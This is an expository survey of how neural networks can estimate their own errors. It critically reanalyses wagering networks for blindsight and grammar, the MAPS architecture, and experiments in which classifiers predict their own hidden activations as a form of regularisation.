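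Softmax probabilities can mislead when the input is unfamiliar. If the digit classifier is given a picture of a shoe, it must still divide a probability of 1 between "3" and "8", because it has no output for "neither". Softmax also depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 12 and 10, which suggest strong evidence for both digits, give the same confidence (0.88) as scores of 0 and −2, which suggest little evidence for either. Tripling scores of 2 and 0 to 6 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.88 to 0.998 without changing the answer. *Igeood* (2022) notes that softmax probabilities are usually "spiky", with nearly all the probability on one answer, which makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

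### Training a network to predict its own failures

A researcher can also train the network to predict its errors directly. For the digit classifier, the researcher freezes its 203 numbers, runs it on pictures outside its training set, and records whether each answer is right. A new output unit then receives the three hidden activations and learns to give 1 for errors and 0 for correct answers. Its three weights and one bias add only four numbers to the network.

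Another possible target is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct digit. If it labelled a 3 as "8" with a probability of 0.9, its ordinary confidence is 0.9 but the target is at most 0.1. The new unit therefore learns to give low values when the classifier is confidently wrong, if the hidden activations contain some sign of the error.

That sign may have little to do with the network's own processing. Like a probe, the new unit may only be detecting smudged pictures. If so, a predictor trained on the pictures alone would do just as well. Training the unit also requires someone who knows the right answers, and a unit trained only on digits has no basis for judging a shoe. Wagering networks, in which a second network bets on the first one's answers, extend this approach.

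### First-order and second-order confidence

Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, call confidence first-order if it depends only on the states that produced the decision, and second-order if it comes from a separate system that also takes other factors into account.

Softmax confidence is first-order, so it can indicate that an answer is a guess but not that it is probably wrong. The digit classifier always gives the more probable of two digits, so its confidence is never below 0.5. A trained failure predictor can indicate a probable error, and so can a recurrent network once later processing favours the other response.

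The definition of second-order confidence combines two features, a separate system and further evidence, which do not always occur together:

| Signal | What it reads | Uses evidence that arrives after the decision | Separate part that evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | The output scores | No | None |
| Response conflict | The two response units | Yes | One unit that multiplies |
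| The critic | The letter and the response | Yes | A whole module |
| Trained failure predictor | The hidden activations | No | One trained unit |

In response conflict, the further evidence comes from the same units that made the decision, measured a moment later. The failure predictor is a separate component, but it receives only information that the classifier already had.

Models of human confidence divide in a similar way. In what Fleming and colleagues call direct-translation models, the strength of the evidence determines both the choice and the confidence in it. Other models add processing after the decision, which can explain how brain damage makes some patients' confidence less accurate without impairing their performance on the task.

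### What error detection shows about self-representation

A system that reliably flags its own errors must have information about whether its answers are correct. If the flag also changes what the system does next, as when conflict adjusts attention, the system uses that information, which is claim (c). Neither ability shows that the system represents its own processing as mistaken, which would be a form of claim (d).

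The conflict detector responds when two responses are active at once, which coincides with an error on most trials but not all. If a researcher changed SHS to SSS just after the network had correctly pressed left, activity in the right-hand unit would probably rise, and the detector could signal an error that never happened. If the letters disappeared before the network had identified the middle one, the wrong response could stay dominant and the detector would miss a real error. People have a similar weakness. Rabbitt and Vyas found that they correct fewer of their errors when the stimulus is shorter.

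Error signals also occur in people who do not know they have made an error. Yeung and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to look away from a stimulus but sometimes glanced towards it, then quickly corrected themselves without noticing the mistake. The error-related negativity was as large after these glances as after errors they did notice. Heyes and colleagues describe how skilled typists automatically slow down slightly on the keystroke after a mistake, while their ability to report the mistake depends on different factors. A small network that slows down after its errors, like the one with the critic, has reproduced only the automatic adjustment.

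Stronger evidence for (d) would come from a system whose confidence could break down while its first-order performance stayed the same, since that would suggest the confidence relies on a separate representation. But Fleming and colleagues caution that a separate representation need not represent the decision. It could be a second estimate of what is on the screen.

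## A second network that bets on the first one's answers

The trained failure predictor adds a single unit to a classifier. Axel Cleeremans, Bert Timmermans and Antoine Pasquali, all then at the Université libre de Bruxelles, instead used a whole second-order network to evaluate answers. It receives activity from the first-order network that performs the task and places a high or low bet on each answer. They wanted to explain how people become aware of what they know, so they compared their networks with people who bet on their own decisions.

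### Knowledge in the system and knowledge for the system

The idea behind these pairs comes from Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who in 1993 distinguished knowledge in a system from knowledge for the system. Hinton's family-tree network has only the first kind. In *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (2007), Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali propose that a second network could take the first one's representations as input and do something new with them, such as judging whether a pattern is familiar.

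That condition is easy to meet, and Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans later tightened it in *Know thyself* (2010). They require the system to reach its first-order knowledge by a route separate from the one that leads from input to answer. The system must also represent how accurate that knowledge is, a point they take from the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner. A content such as "this is a 3" can be held with different attitudes, as in "I know that this is a 3" or "I am guessing that this is a 3". A high or low bet crudely expresses that attitude.

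### The 2007 networks

Both pairs of networks from 2007 worked on digits. In one, the first-order network had 20 input units for the shape of the digit, 5 hidden units and 10 output units. The second-order network received the 5 hidden activations and had to reproduce the activations of all 35 units. After 50 to 100 epochs (passes through the ten digits), its error had fallen by a larger proportion than the first-order network's. Cleeremans and colleagues conclude that the second-order network was extracting information about the overall state that the first-order network could not use.

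The task was easier than it sounds. The second-order network had just received five of the 35 numbers, and the ten output activations followed from those five by a fixed calculation. That left only the 20 inputs to infer, and there were only ten possible input patterns. Once the first-order network had stopped changing, a lookup table with ten rows could have done the task.

In the other pair, the second-order network learned to bet high when the first-order network had named a digit correctly and low when it had not. The first-order network had 7 inputs, like the segments of a digital watch display, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. Its hidden units fed another 100 hidden units in the second-order network, which had one output for a high bet and one for a low bet. To model high and low awareness, Cleeremans and colleagues gave the second-order network a learning rate (the size of each training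 step) of either 0.1 or 0.0000001.

The second network's bets were good at first, got worse until about epoch 40, and then improved again. Early in training nearly all of the first network's answers were wrong, so the second network did well by betting low, and later it did well by betting high because most answers were right. Around epoch 40, half the answers were right and the bets were no better than chance.

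A bettor that ignored the individual digits and followed only the overall accuracy would produce the same dip. Always betting high is right as often as the answers are correct, and always betting low is right as often as they are wrong, so the better strategy's score falls to 50% only when half the answers are correct. A network that could tell its correct answers from its errors would have done better than chance at that point, and these networks did not. Their good scores at the beginning and end of training are therefore weak evidence that they monitored individual answers.

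### Betting as a measure of awareness

The bets imitate post-decision wagering, a method that Persaud, McLeod and Cowey used in 2007 to measure awareness. After each decision, the participant places a high or low bet on being right. If participants perform above chance but bet no higher when right than when wrong, the experimenters conclude that their knowledge was unconscious.

One participant, GY, had blindsight: he could locate some objects without being aware of seeing them. People with blindsight commonly have damage to the primary visual cortex. GY located faint stimuli in his blind field well above chance but bet badly on his answers. When the stimuli were clear, he did both well.

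The method assumes that people bet to maximise their winnings. In *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness* (2009), which reports an earlier version of the 2010 simulations, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans point out that a bet is a decision about a decision and can be biased, as a confidence rating can. A cautious person may bet low on answers they know are probably right.

### How the comparator works

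The 2010 networks for blindsight and grammar work in three steps:

1. The first-order network is an autoassociator, which means that it learns to reproduce its input at its output. In the blindsight task, the most active output unit gives the location of the stimulus.
2. Each pair of corresponding input and output units has a comparator unit, which calculates the input minus the output. Its connections are fixed, so training never changes them.
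3. Two betting units each receive a weighted sum of these differences, and the more active one decides the bet. Training adjusts these weights so that correct answers lead to high bets and errors to low ones.

For example, suppose there are three possible locations and the stimulus is in the middle, so the input is (0, 1, 0). If the output is (0.05, 0.85, 0.05), the first network answers "middle". The differences are −0.05, 0.15 and −0.05, which add up to 0.05 if all the weights are 1. If the output is (0.2, 0.15, 0.1), the first network wrongly answers "left", and the differences add up to 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.3, the second network would bet high on the correct answer and low on the wrong one.

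However, a weighted sum of positive and negative differences misses some errors. If the output is (1, 0, 0), the network is confidently wrong, but the differences are −1, 1 and 0, which cancel out. Changing the weights does not solve this, because a larger weight on the middle location raises the sum when the network mistakes "middle" for "left" but lowers it by the same amount when the network mistakes "left" for "middle". The gap units in the digit classifier avoided this problem by setting negative differences to zero.

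In an autoassociator, the input is also the correct answer, so the comparator receives both the network's answer and the answer it should have given. Yeung and colleagues showed that a conflict detector can catch many errors without being given the correct answer.

### Blindsight: less sensitive or more cautious?

Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 networks to locate a stimulus and bet on the answer at the same time. They tested the networks on the patterns from training, which stood for clear stimuli, and on noisier versions, which stood for faint ones. Accuracy was almost the same, at 80.0% for clear stimuli and 78.5% for faint ones. A bet is advantageous if it is high on a correct answer or low on an error. The networks placed advantageous bets on 66% of clear trials but only 48.5% of faint ones, which they describe as chance level. Pasquali and colleagues conclude that the networks reproduce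 GY's combination of good performance and poor betting.

But 50% is not the right measure of chance here. With faint stimuli, the networks bet high on 31% of trials. If those bets had been unrelated to accuracy, 0.31 × 0.785 + 0.69 × 0.215 of them would have been advantageous, or about 39%. The networks did almost ten points better. Their published results also allow a comparison of high bets after correct answers and after errors:

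| | High bets after correct answers | High bets after errors | Advantageous bets | Advantageous if always betting high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, faint stimuli | 29 of 78.5 (37%) | 2 of 21.5 (9%) | 48.5% | 78.5% |
| Networks, clear stimuli | 50.5 of 80 (63%) | 4.5 of 20 (22.5%) | 66% | 80% |
| GY, faint stimuli | 12 of 74 (16%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 32% | 74% |
| GY, clear stimuli | 72 of 90 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 80% | 90% |

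With faint stimuli, the networks were four times as likely to bet high after a correct answer as after an error, so their bets carried information about accuracy. The main difference between the two conditions was how often the networks bet high, which was on 31% of faint trials and 55% of clear ones.

Type-2 sensitivity hardly differed between faint and clear stimuli. By one measure, the odds of a high bet (high bets divided by low bets) were 5.7 times as high after correct answers as after errors for faint stimuli, and 5.9 times as high for clear ones. The type-2 AUROC differed more, at 0.64 for faint stimuli and 0.70 for clear ones. But with only two possible bets, many pairs of answers are tied, so this measure also depends on how often a network bets high.

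Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate sensitivity from bias, offers another check. It assumes that confidence follows one bell curve for correct answers and another for errors, and that the network bets high when confidence exceeds a cut-off. If the curves have equal width, their centres are 0.99 standard deviations apart for faint stimuli and 1.09 for clear ones. If we keep the distance for faint stimuli but lower the cut-off until 63% of correct answers receive a high bet, as they did with clear stimuli, 65.5% of bets would be advantageous, compared with the 66% for clear stimuli. Less cautious betting could therefore explain nearly all of the difference, although this estimate is rough because the networks made fairly few errors and the published percentages are rounded.

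The comparator probably makes the networks bet low more often when there is noise. If the autoassociator does not reproduce the noise, the differences between input and output grow even when the network has found the right location, and larger differences lead to low bets.

With faint stimuli, GY bet high slightly less often after correct answers than after errors, so his bets gave no useful information about whether he was right. With clear stimuli, he bet high four times as often after correct answers as after errors. The networks reproduce his caution with faint stimuli but not his loss of sensitivity. That loss of sensitivity is the stronger reason to think he was unaware of what he knew.

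Always betting high would have earned more points than the trained networks' bets, with both faint and clear stimuli, because most of the answers on which they bet low were also right (72% for faint stimuli and 66% for clear ones). If a high bet wins or loses 2 points and a low bet wins or loses 1, the networks would earn 84 points in 100 trials with faint stimuli and 106 with clear ones, whereas always betting high would earn 114 and 120. The networks were trained to bet high on right answers and low on wrong ones, not to win points, but always betting high would have matched more answers too.

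### Learning to bet before learning the task

In the blindsight simulation, the second-order network learned to bet on the same patterns that the first-order network was learning to locate, so it could have learned only which patterns were difficult and nothing more general about errors. Pasquali and colleagues addressed this possibility with a second task, artificial grammar learning.

In the human version, people memorise strings of letters such as TSXVPP without knowing that a set of rules generated them. They can then tell which new strings follow the rules, though they usually cannot state the rules. Persaud and colleagues' participants did this well but bet badly on their answers, and their bets improved after the experimenters told them the rules.

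Pasquali and colleagues first trained the simulated networks on random patterns, before introducing any letters. The first-order network learned from only half of these patterns, so it reproduced some well and others badly. The second-order network learned to bet high when the first-order network's output matched its input and low when it did not. The researchers then reset the first-order network to its starting weights, froze the second-order network, and trained the first-order network on the letter strings.

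A trained failure predictor might only learn which inputs are difficult. The second-order network could not have learned this about the letter strings, because its weights stopped changing before it received any. If its bets still follow accuracy, it must be using something that random patterns and letter strings have in common, namely the size and pattern of the mismatch. People can likewise bet on their performance in a new task without relearning how to bet.

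Pasquali and colleagues could not tell a network the rules, so they trained one set of 15 networks briefly and another set for longer. After brief training, 72% of answers were correct and 56% of bets were advantageous. After longer training, the figures were 98% and 65%.

With brief training, the networks bet high after 51% of correct answers and 30% of errors, so the frozen betting weights carried over to new material, though not very well. With longer training, the rates were 65% and 25%, but the 25% is unreliable because only 2% of the answers were errors. Always betting high would again have produced more advantageous bets, 72% with brief training and 98% with longer training.

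The well-trained networks bet low on about a third of the trials even though almost every answer was right. The pre-training may be partly responsible, because it taught the second-order network to bet low whenever input and output differed. The first-order network presumably rejects an ungrammatical string because it fails to reproduce it, so a correct rejection would look like an error in the comparator's output.

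### The gambling task

The third simulation had no comparator. In the Iowa gambling task, players choose cards from four decks. Some decks offer large rewards but lose money in the long run, while others offer small rewards and are better overall. In Persaud and colleagues' version, before turning over each card, players also bet on whether it would win. They usually started choosing good decks long before they started betting well, unless the experimenters regularly asked them about their strategy.

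A network playing this game cannot check its choice by comparing its input with its output, because the input contains no information about which deck is best. Pasquali and colleagues therefore connected the second-order network to the first-order network's hidden units, as in the 2007 betting network. The second-order network learned to bet high when the chosen card won and low when it lost. They trained 15 networks with a low learning rate for the bets and 15 with a high one, leaving the first-order network's learning rate unchanged. Good betting lagged behind good choices at the low rate, as it did in people, but followed them closely at the high rate.

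The result depends directly on the setting that Pasquali and colleagues changed, because a network that takes longer to learn how to bet will bet well later. Slow learning could produce the delay in people, but the result doesn't show that it does. The card's outcome also gives players feedback on their bets. Pasquali and colleagues acknowledge that people could therefore learn to bet well without becoming aware of why a deck is good.

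### Does it matter that the comparator is built in?

One might object that the researchers, not the network, discovered that subtracting the output from the input is useful for judging an answer. Pasquali and colleagues describe this comparison in the 2009 version as "innate and unsupervised", and the network learns only how to use it for betting.

They argue that the comparator provides independent access because it works the same way whatever the first-order task is and however good the first-order network's representations are. They conclude that the gambling network's knowledge remains in the system without becoming available for the system, because the monitoring signals it learns depend on one network's hidden units in one task. They also cite theories that give comparators an important role in human perception and action, and note that other functions could provide the same independence.

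This explains why bets can transfer to a new task. A built-in mechanism can still qualify, since evolution could have built comparators into brains. The comparator also comes closer than the near-tie flag to the stricter standard for metarepresentation, because each of its units relates an output to what that output is meant to reproduce.

However, the comparator reads the input and output units but not the hidden layer. Anyone who can see the stimulus and the full output can calculate the same differences, so the second-order network has no privileged access compared with that observer. The gambling network does read hidden activity, but it is the one that Pasquali and colleagues say lacks knowledge for the system.

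Their account of independence also changed. In 2007, they described second-order networks that read the hidden units as "wholly independent" of the first-order causal chain. In 2010, they placed the gambling network's representations inside that chain, even though this network was connected in much the same way as the 2007 betting network. We therefore can't use independence in this sense to judge how much of its own activity a system monitors.

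Pasquali and colleagues do not claim that any of their networks is conscious, and they leave open whether their mechanism is necessary or sufficient for awareness. They did not test whether the bets could improve the first-order network's performance. They assumed that metarepresentations could control lower-level processing, but the bets in their simulations did not control it.

### MAPS: does the second network improve performance?

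Fifteen years later, Vargas Mazuera and a team that included Pasquali and Cleeremans developed the Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Learning (MAPS), which tested this. Vargas Mazuera describes the system in his master's thesis at the Université de Montréal, *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems* (2025). Errors in the bets now also adjust the main network's weights, so learning to bet can change how the system performs its task.

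MAPS adds a second component, the cascade model, which makes activations build up gradually. At each of 50 steps, a unit's new activation is 2% of the value its current inputs would give plus 98% of its previous activation. With constant inputs, a unit that starts at zero reaches about 64% of the value those inputs would give by the last step. Because the cascade could improve performance by itself, Vargas Mazuera also tested each component separately.

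The tasks were the blindsight and grammar simulations, five simplified Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid, and four multiplayer games from the Melting Pot collection. In the games, the system compares an internal representation of the screen with a reconstruction of it made from the hidden units, and the second-order network uses the difference to place its bet. It learns to bet high when the latest reward is above a running average of recent rewards. This target measures whether things are going better than usual, which is not quite the same as whether the last move was good.

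The results, as accuracy for the first three tasks and reward for the games, were as follows:

| Task | Neither component | Cascade only | Second-order network only | Both (MAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Grammar, 12 epochs | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Grammar, 3 epochs | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Seaquest | 1.21 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 3.06 |
| Asterix | 2.49 | 1.59 | 5.48 | 4.54 |
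| Breakout | 6.10 | 6.84 | 6.22 | 8.07 |
| Space Invaders | 19.71 | 29.62 | 20.95 | 26.80 |
| Freeway | 29.03 | 32.57 | 25.00 | 34.20 |
| Harvest Partnership | 29.21 | 27.15 | 29.03 | 34.52 |
| Harvest Closed | 19.52 | 26.05 | 19.15 | 25.21 |
| Chemistry | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Territory Inside Out | 57.94 | 41.98 | 54.04 | 48.47 |

In the perceptual tasks, most of the improvement came from the cascade. The second-order network alone made no significant difference in blindsight or after longer grammar training, even though each result came from 500 runs. After brief grammar training, it helped by 3 percentage points, compared with 7 for the cascade alone.

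The second-order network learned to bet, with a betting accuracy of 0.86 on the blindsight task, compared with 0.50 in the setting without a second-order network. But the main network was right about 96% of the time, so if betting accuracy means the share of advantageous bets, always betting high would have scored higher.

Among the games, the clearest evidence for combining the two components comes from Seaquest, in which the player has to avoid enemies, rescue divers and surface for air. Each component alone scored slightly below the baseline, but the two together scored more than twice the baseline. The pattern was similar in Harvest Partnership, with a smaller gain. MAPS also clearly beat the baseline in Breakout, Space Invaders and Harvest Closed, although in the last two the cascade alone scored at least as well.

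The second-order network alone appears to help in Asterix, but the evidence is weak. In the games, Vargas Mazuera ran each setting only three times, and counts this result as significant based on a t-score of 2.22. For two groups of three runs, the usual two-sided 5% threshold is about 2.78. By that standard, the second-order network alone produced no significant gain in reward in any of the nine games.

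He also compares MAPS with actor-critic systems, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how well things are going. He concludes that MAPS performs better in all five Atari-style games, based on its higher t-scores against the baseline. But a t-score depends on how much the runs vary as well as on the average reward. In Space Invaders, the actor-critic system earned 59.3 on average, more than twice as much as MAPS, and in Breakout it earned 11.7, compared with 8.1 for MAPS.

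The multiplayer results are also less favourable than an earlier report suggested. In a short paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), the team named Territory Inside Out as a game in which MAPS performed strongly, but in the thesis MAPS scored below the baseline in that game. The versions may not be comparable. A conference submission, *MAPS* (2025), uses the name for a system that has the cascade in both networks but omits it in the multiplayer games. The thesis version has the cascade only in the main network and keeps it in the multiplayer games.

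Vargas Mazuera also tested whether the second-order network reduces catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier skills when they train on something else. While the system learned a new game, he kept a frozen copy of the network from the previous game and penalised the new network for moving too far from it. With a second-order network, the system kept 45% of its earlier performance on average after one new game, and 84% at best. After two or more new games, its performance fell to about the level of random play.

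The second-order network adds only about 1.5% to the number of parameters and 7% to the training time in the Atari-style games. The cascade adds much more computation because it repeats the calculation 50 times, and training MAPS took about ten times as long as training the baseline.

Where the second-order network does improve performance in combination with the cascade, the gain may come from having an extra training signal rather than from evaluating answers. Training the second-order network also changes the main network's weights, and an extra signal can improve a network's representations whatever the signal is about. One could test this by training the same second-order network on bets shuffled between trials. If the gains remained, they could not be due to self-evaluation.

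## Training a network to predict its own activations

A network can also learn to predict its own activations. Unlike the task of the second-order network in MAPS, this requires no judgement of whether things are going well. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary classifiers to do this in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*. They conclude that it makes a network simpler, and they propose that a simpler network is also easier for others to predict. Co-author Michael Graziano, a Princeton neuroscientist, is known for the theory that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention.

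### A loss with a moving target

To make the digit classifier predict itself, a researcher adds three outputs, one for each hidden unit, and trains the network on the combined loss

L = L_class + w · Σᵢ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, aᵢ is the activation of hidden unit i, âᵢ is the network's prediction of it, and w is the self-modelling weight, which sets how much self-prediction counts. If the hidden activations are 2, 0.5 and 0, and the predictions are 1.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the squared errors are 0.04, 0 and 0.01. Self-prediction then adds 0.05 to the loss if w is 1, and 2.5 if w is 50.

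In classification, the target stays fixed as the network's weights change, since a picture of a 3 is still a 3. But when a network predicts its own hidden activations, the target changes as training adjusts the weights. The self-prediction loss can therefore fall because the predictions improve, or because the activations become easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues expected the second effect and designed their experiments to look for it.

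### What they built and measured

They used three standard datasets. For MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the networks had one hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units. For CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, they used ResNet-18, a much larger image network, with an extra layer of 2,000 units before the output. For IMDB, which contains film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, the network had a hidden layer of 128 units. They trained each version ten times with different random seeds.

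The first measure of complexity is the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in the final layer. Weights of −2, −1, 1 and 2 have a spread of about 1.6, and halving them all halves the spread. Regularisation methods discourage a network from learning needlessly complicated solutions, often by keeping its weights small. The best-known method, weight decay, adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss.

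The second measure, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), roughly counts the parameters a network uses. In a network with two weights, for example, moving them by u and v from their trained values might raise the loss by u² + v². The settings that raise the loss by less than 0.04 then form a disc of radius 0.2, and those that raise it by less than 0.01 form a disc of radius 0.1, so dividing the limit by four divides the area by four. If the second weight made no difference, the loss would rise by only u², and the settings would form a strip whose width halves when the limit is divided by four. The RLCT is the exponent relating the size of the region to the limit, which is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. In this example, each weight that affects the loss adds ½ to the RLCT, and a weight that has no effect adds nothing.

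Nobody can calculate the RLCT exactly for most real networks, so Premakumar and colleagues estimated it by moving the trained weights at random and tracking the loss. They chose the sampling settings partly by looking at the loss curves, and a standard check on the sampling gave lower values than they expected. They also note that the loss sometimes fell during sampling, especially when the weight given to self-modelling was very high, which means training had not reached a minimum. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the networks with the strongest self-modelling.

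### Simpler networks, but rarely more accurate ones

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modelling weights | 1 to 50 | Three values | 100 and 500 |
| Spread of final-layer weights | Narrower, especially at high weights | Narrower, but no steady trend | Narrower, especially at 500 |
| RLCT | Lower, especially at high weights | Lower, especially at high weights | Lower, especially at 500 |
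| Test accuracy | No gain; the smallest networks collapsed at high weights | No gain | Small gain, mainly at 500 |

Self-prediction lowered both measures on all three datasets, which is good evidence that it changes the network. The effect persisted on CIFAR-10 even though Premakumar and colleagues also used another form of regularisation there, training on randomly rotated, shifted and flipped pictures.

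The practical benefit is less clear. People regularise networks mainly to improve their performance on new examples, and only the IMDB networks improved, slightly. The collapse of the smallest MNIST networks is unsurprising, since a network with 64 hidden units has little capacity for a second task with a weight of 50.

A commenter on the team's forum post, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, suggested that the other networks kept their accuracy because they were larger than the task required. On this view, self-prediction uses up spare capacity that a network might otherwise use to memorise the training examples. If so, the highest self-modelling weight a network can have without losing accuracy should fall as its main task gets harder. The commenter also pointed out that the paper reports accuracy for classification but not for self-prediction, so we do not know how well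 these networks modelled themselves.

### The output layer can copy

In the MNIST networks, the output layer receives the hidden activations and has to predict those same activations. It can do this perfectly by copying each one, using a weight of 1 from the matching hidden unit, a weight of 0 from every other unit, and no bias. In a network with 512 hidden units, this means setting 512 of the 262,144 self-prediction weights to 1 and the rest to 0. These weights don't encode why a unit is active or what effect its activity will have.

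The team acknowledge in their post that copying looks like the best solution. If the network copied perfectly, its matrix of self-prediction weights, W, would equal the identity matrix I, which leaves every activation unchanged. They report that W moved towards I during training, but the difference W − I did not approach zero. They take this as evidence against a trivial solution.

Another commenter did not see why perfect copying would make classification worse, since the classification outputs have their own weights, which copying would leave unconstrained. The team replied that training finds local optima, which may not be the best overall solution, and that the two tasks interact through the hidden layer.

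W might differ from I even if the network is only copying its activations. Suppose two hidden units always have the same activation. The network can correctly predict each one as half of the first plus half of the second, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 0. Large hidden layers often contain units that carry overlapping information, so the weights alone do not show whether a network is doing more than copying.

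The team also report that the benefits persisted when networks predicted the activations of earlier layers. Copying these activations is harder because the output layer receives only what the layers in between preserve. This makes the finding more interesting than the MNIST result, but a good prediction could still be a copy passed through several layers.

Copying satisfies a loose definition of a self-model, since some of the network's outputs describe its own states. But claim (c) is not true here because the trained network does not use those outputs, just as nothing used the near-tie flag until it had a switch. The network also does not have to learn what would happen if a unit changed, unlike the networks in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), which learn from interventions on their own parts.

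### Smaller activations also lower the loss

Copying doesn't explain why self-prediction would make a network simpler. A second shortcut might. Suppose the weight from a hidden unit to its own prediction is 0.9 instead of 1, and all other weights into that prediction are 0:

| Activation | Prediction | Squared error | Error as a share of the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 10% |
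| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 10% |

If a network's prediction of an activation is 10% too low, halving both the activation and the prediction cuts the squared-error loss to a quarter, but the prediction is still 10% too low. A fair measure of self-prediction would therefore divide the error by the size of the activations, or by how much they vary from picture to picture.

In this example, the squared error is 0.01 times the squared activation. If the self-modelling weight is 50, the penalty is 0.5 times the squared activation, and training can reduce it by making the unit less active. The penalty is larger at the start of training, when the copying weights are usually close to zero. The prediction is then also close to zero, so the squared error is roughly the squared activation.

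Shrinking activations may also help explain why the networks never copied perfectly. With a copying weight of 0.9, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is −0.8 when the activation is 2, but only −0.2 when it is 1. Halving the activation therefore cuts the slope to a quarter, so training improves the copy more slowly. A network whose activations shrink early in training could keep an imperfect copy for a long time.

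If the copy became perfect, the self-prediction error would be zero whatever the activations were, so it would no longer put pressure on them. In a network of this kind, self-prediction can therefore simplify the hidden layer only while the predictions are imperfect. This is a difficulty for the idea that the benefit comes from having a good self-model.

### Is this just activation regularisation?

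The first commenter to raise the shrinking problem imagined an extreme case in which a network always predicts 0 for every activation in a layer, and training makes those activations very small. The predictions become accurate without the network modelling itself. This is an indirect form of activation regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared activations to the loss. The commenter added that the network could also predict some other fixed set of numbers.

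The team replied with a short derivation. If a is the list of hidden activations and b the list of biases, the self-prediction error is

‖Wa + b − a‖² = ‖(W − I)a + b‖² = ‖Ea + b‖²

where E stands for W − I and ‖…‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Ordinary activation regularisation uses ‖a‖². The team agreed that the two resemble each other, with E setting the strength of the penalty. With b at zero and every unit copied at 0.9, the self-prediction error is exactly 0.01 times ‖a‖².

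But they argued that self-prediction is more complicated than a push towards zero, for two reasons. First, W and a change together during training, so the strength of the penalty keeps changing. Second, the gradient (the slope that training follows) for W is 2EAAᵀ, where A contains the activations for many examples. This gradient depends on how the units' activations vary together, while weight decay does not depend on the data.

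The second point is correct but does not answer the objection, because 2EAAᵀ describes how training adjusts the self-prediction weights. Simplifying the network depends on the gradient with respect to the hidden activations. With b at zero, that gradient is 2EᵀEa, compared with 2a for ordinary activation regularisation. If the network copies every unit equally well, the two differ only in strength. If it copies one unit perfectly and another at 0.9 of its value, only the second is pushed to shrink. Self-prediction could therefore selectively penalise activity that the network predicts badly. That would be closer to what Premakumar and colleagues have in mind, but researchers still need to show that this selective effect occurs and that it matters.

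The shrinking explanation is also incomplete, because shrinking alone could widen the distribution of final-layer weights, the opposite of what Premakumar and colleagues found. If a hidden unit's activation falls from 2 to 1, the weights from that unit to the classification outputs have to double to produce the same scores. But the size of each update to those weights is proportional to the activation, so smaller activations also slow the weights' growth. We can't tell from the equations which effect is larger.

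The commenter therefore asked whether plain activation regularisation would produce the same drop in weight spread and RLCT. A researcher could test this by training a third group of networks with a penalty on ‖a‖² in place of self-prediction, choosing its strength so that the activations are about as large as in the self-modelling networks. If both complexity measures fell by the same amount, self-prediction would have added nothing beyond smaller activations. A fourth group could predict the activations of a different, frozen network, to test whether it matters that a network predicts its own activations.

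The team called the comparison a great idea and promised to run it and report the results. In July 2026, there were still no results from the comparison in the discussion under *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer* or on the team's project page, which cites the paper only as a preprint.

### A penalty on unusual activity

The closest thing to the missing control is an unrelated project, *Gaussian Neural Networks* (Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß, 2026). Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß observe that ordinary networks don't explicitly represent which activations are normal, so they give each hidden unit a learned expected activation and variance. The loss penalizes a unit for departing from its expected activation, more heavily when the variance is small. This resembles the commenter's case of a fixed guess, except that training can adjust the guess.

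The simplest version of this method adds three parameters per hidden unit. It beat a plain network on nine of ten datasets and tied on the other. The improvement was sometimes substantial when the network predicted a quantity, such as the noise from an aircraft wing. In the five classification tasks, it was at most 0.2 percentage points, no more than the variation between runs. So a network can benefit from a penalty on unusual activity without predicting each activation separately on each example. But Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß did not measure weight spread or the RLCT, so their experiments can't be used to determine what happened in the self-modelling networks.

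They also tested whether a network trained this way is better at recognising its own errors, which Premakumar and colleagues did not test. They added random noise to the hidden activations, in proportion to the learned variances, and used the resulting uncertainty about the answer as a warning of a possible error. In four of the five classification tasks, both versions of their network separated errors from correct answers slightly less well than a standard network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the simpler version had a type-2 AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.90 for the standard network. A network can evidently learn what its activity normally looks like without getting better at detecting its own errors.

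### Holding the target still

Another way to separate better predictions from easier targets is a stop-gradient, which makes the training algorithm treat a number as fixed. It is common in methods that train a network to predict its own representations, where the easiest solution is to make every representation the same. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) interprets several of these methods as approximately maximising entropy, which keeps the representations varied. *VCLMU* (2026), a model of how cells respond to interventions, uses a stop-gradient so that the target does not move merely to match the prediction, and separately trains the target to match observed data.

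In the self-modelling networks, the hidden activation appears twice in the loss, as the target and as the input to the prediction. With an activation of 2 and a copying weight of 0.9, the slope of the loss through the target is 0.4, which pushes the activation down. The slope through the prediction is −0.36, which pushes it up, because the prediction of 1.8 is too low. The two nearly cancel, leaving a slope of 0.04 and a slight push downwards.

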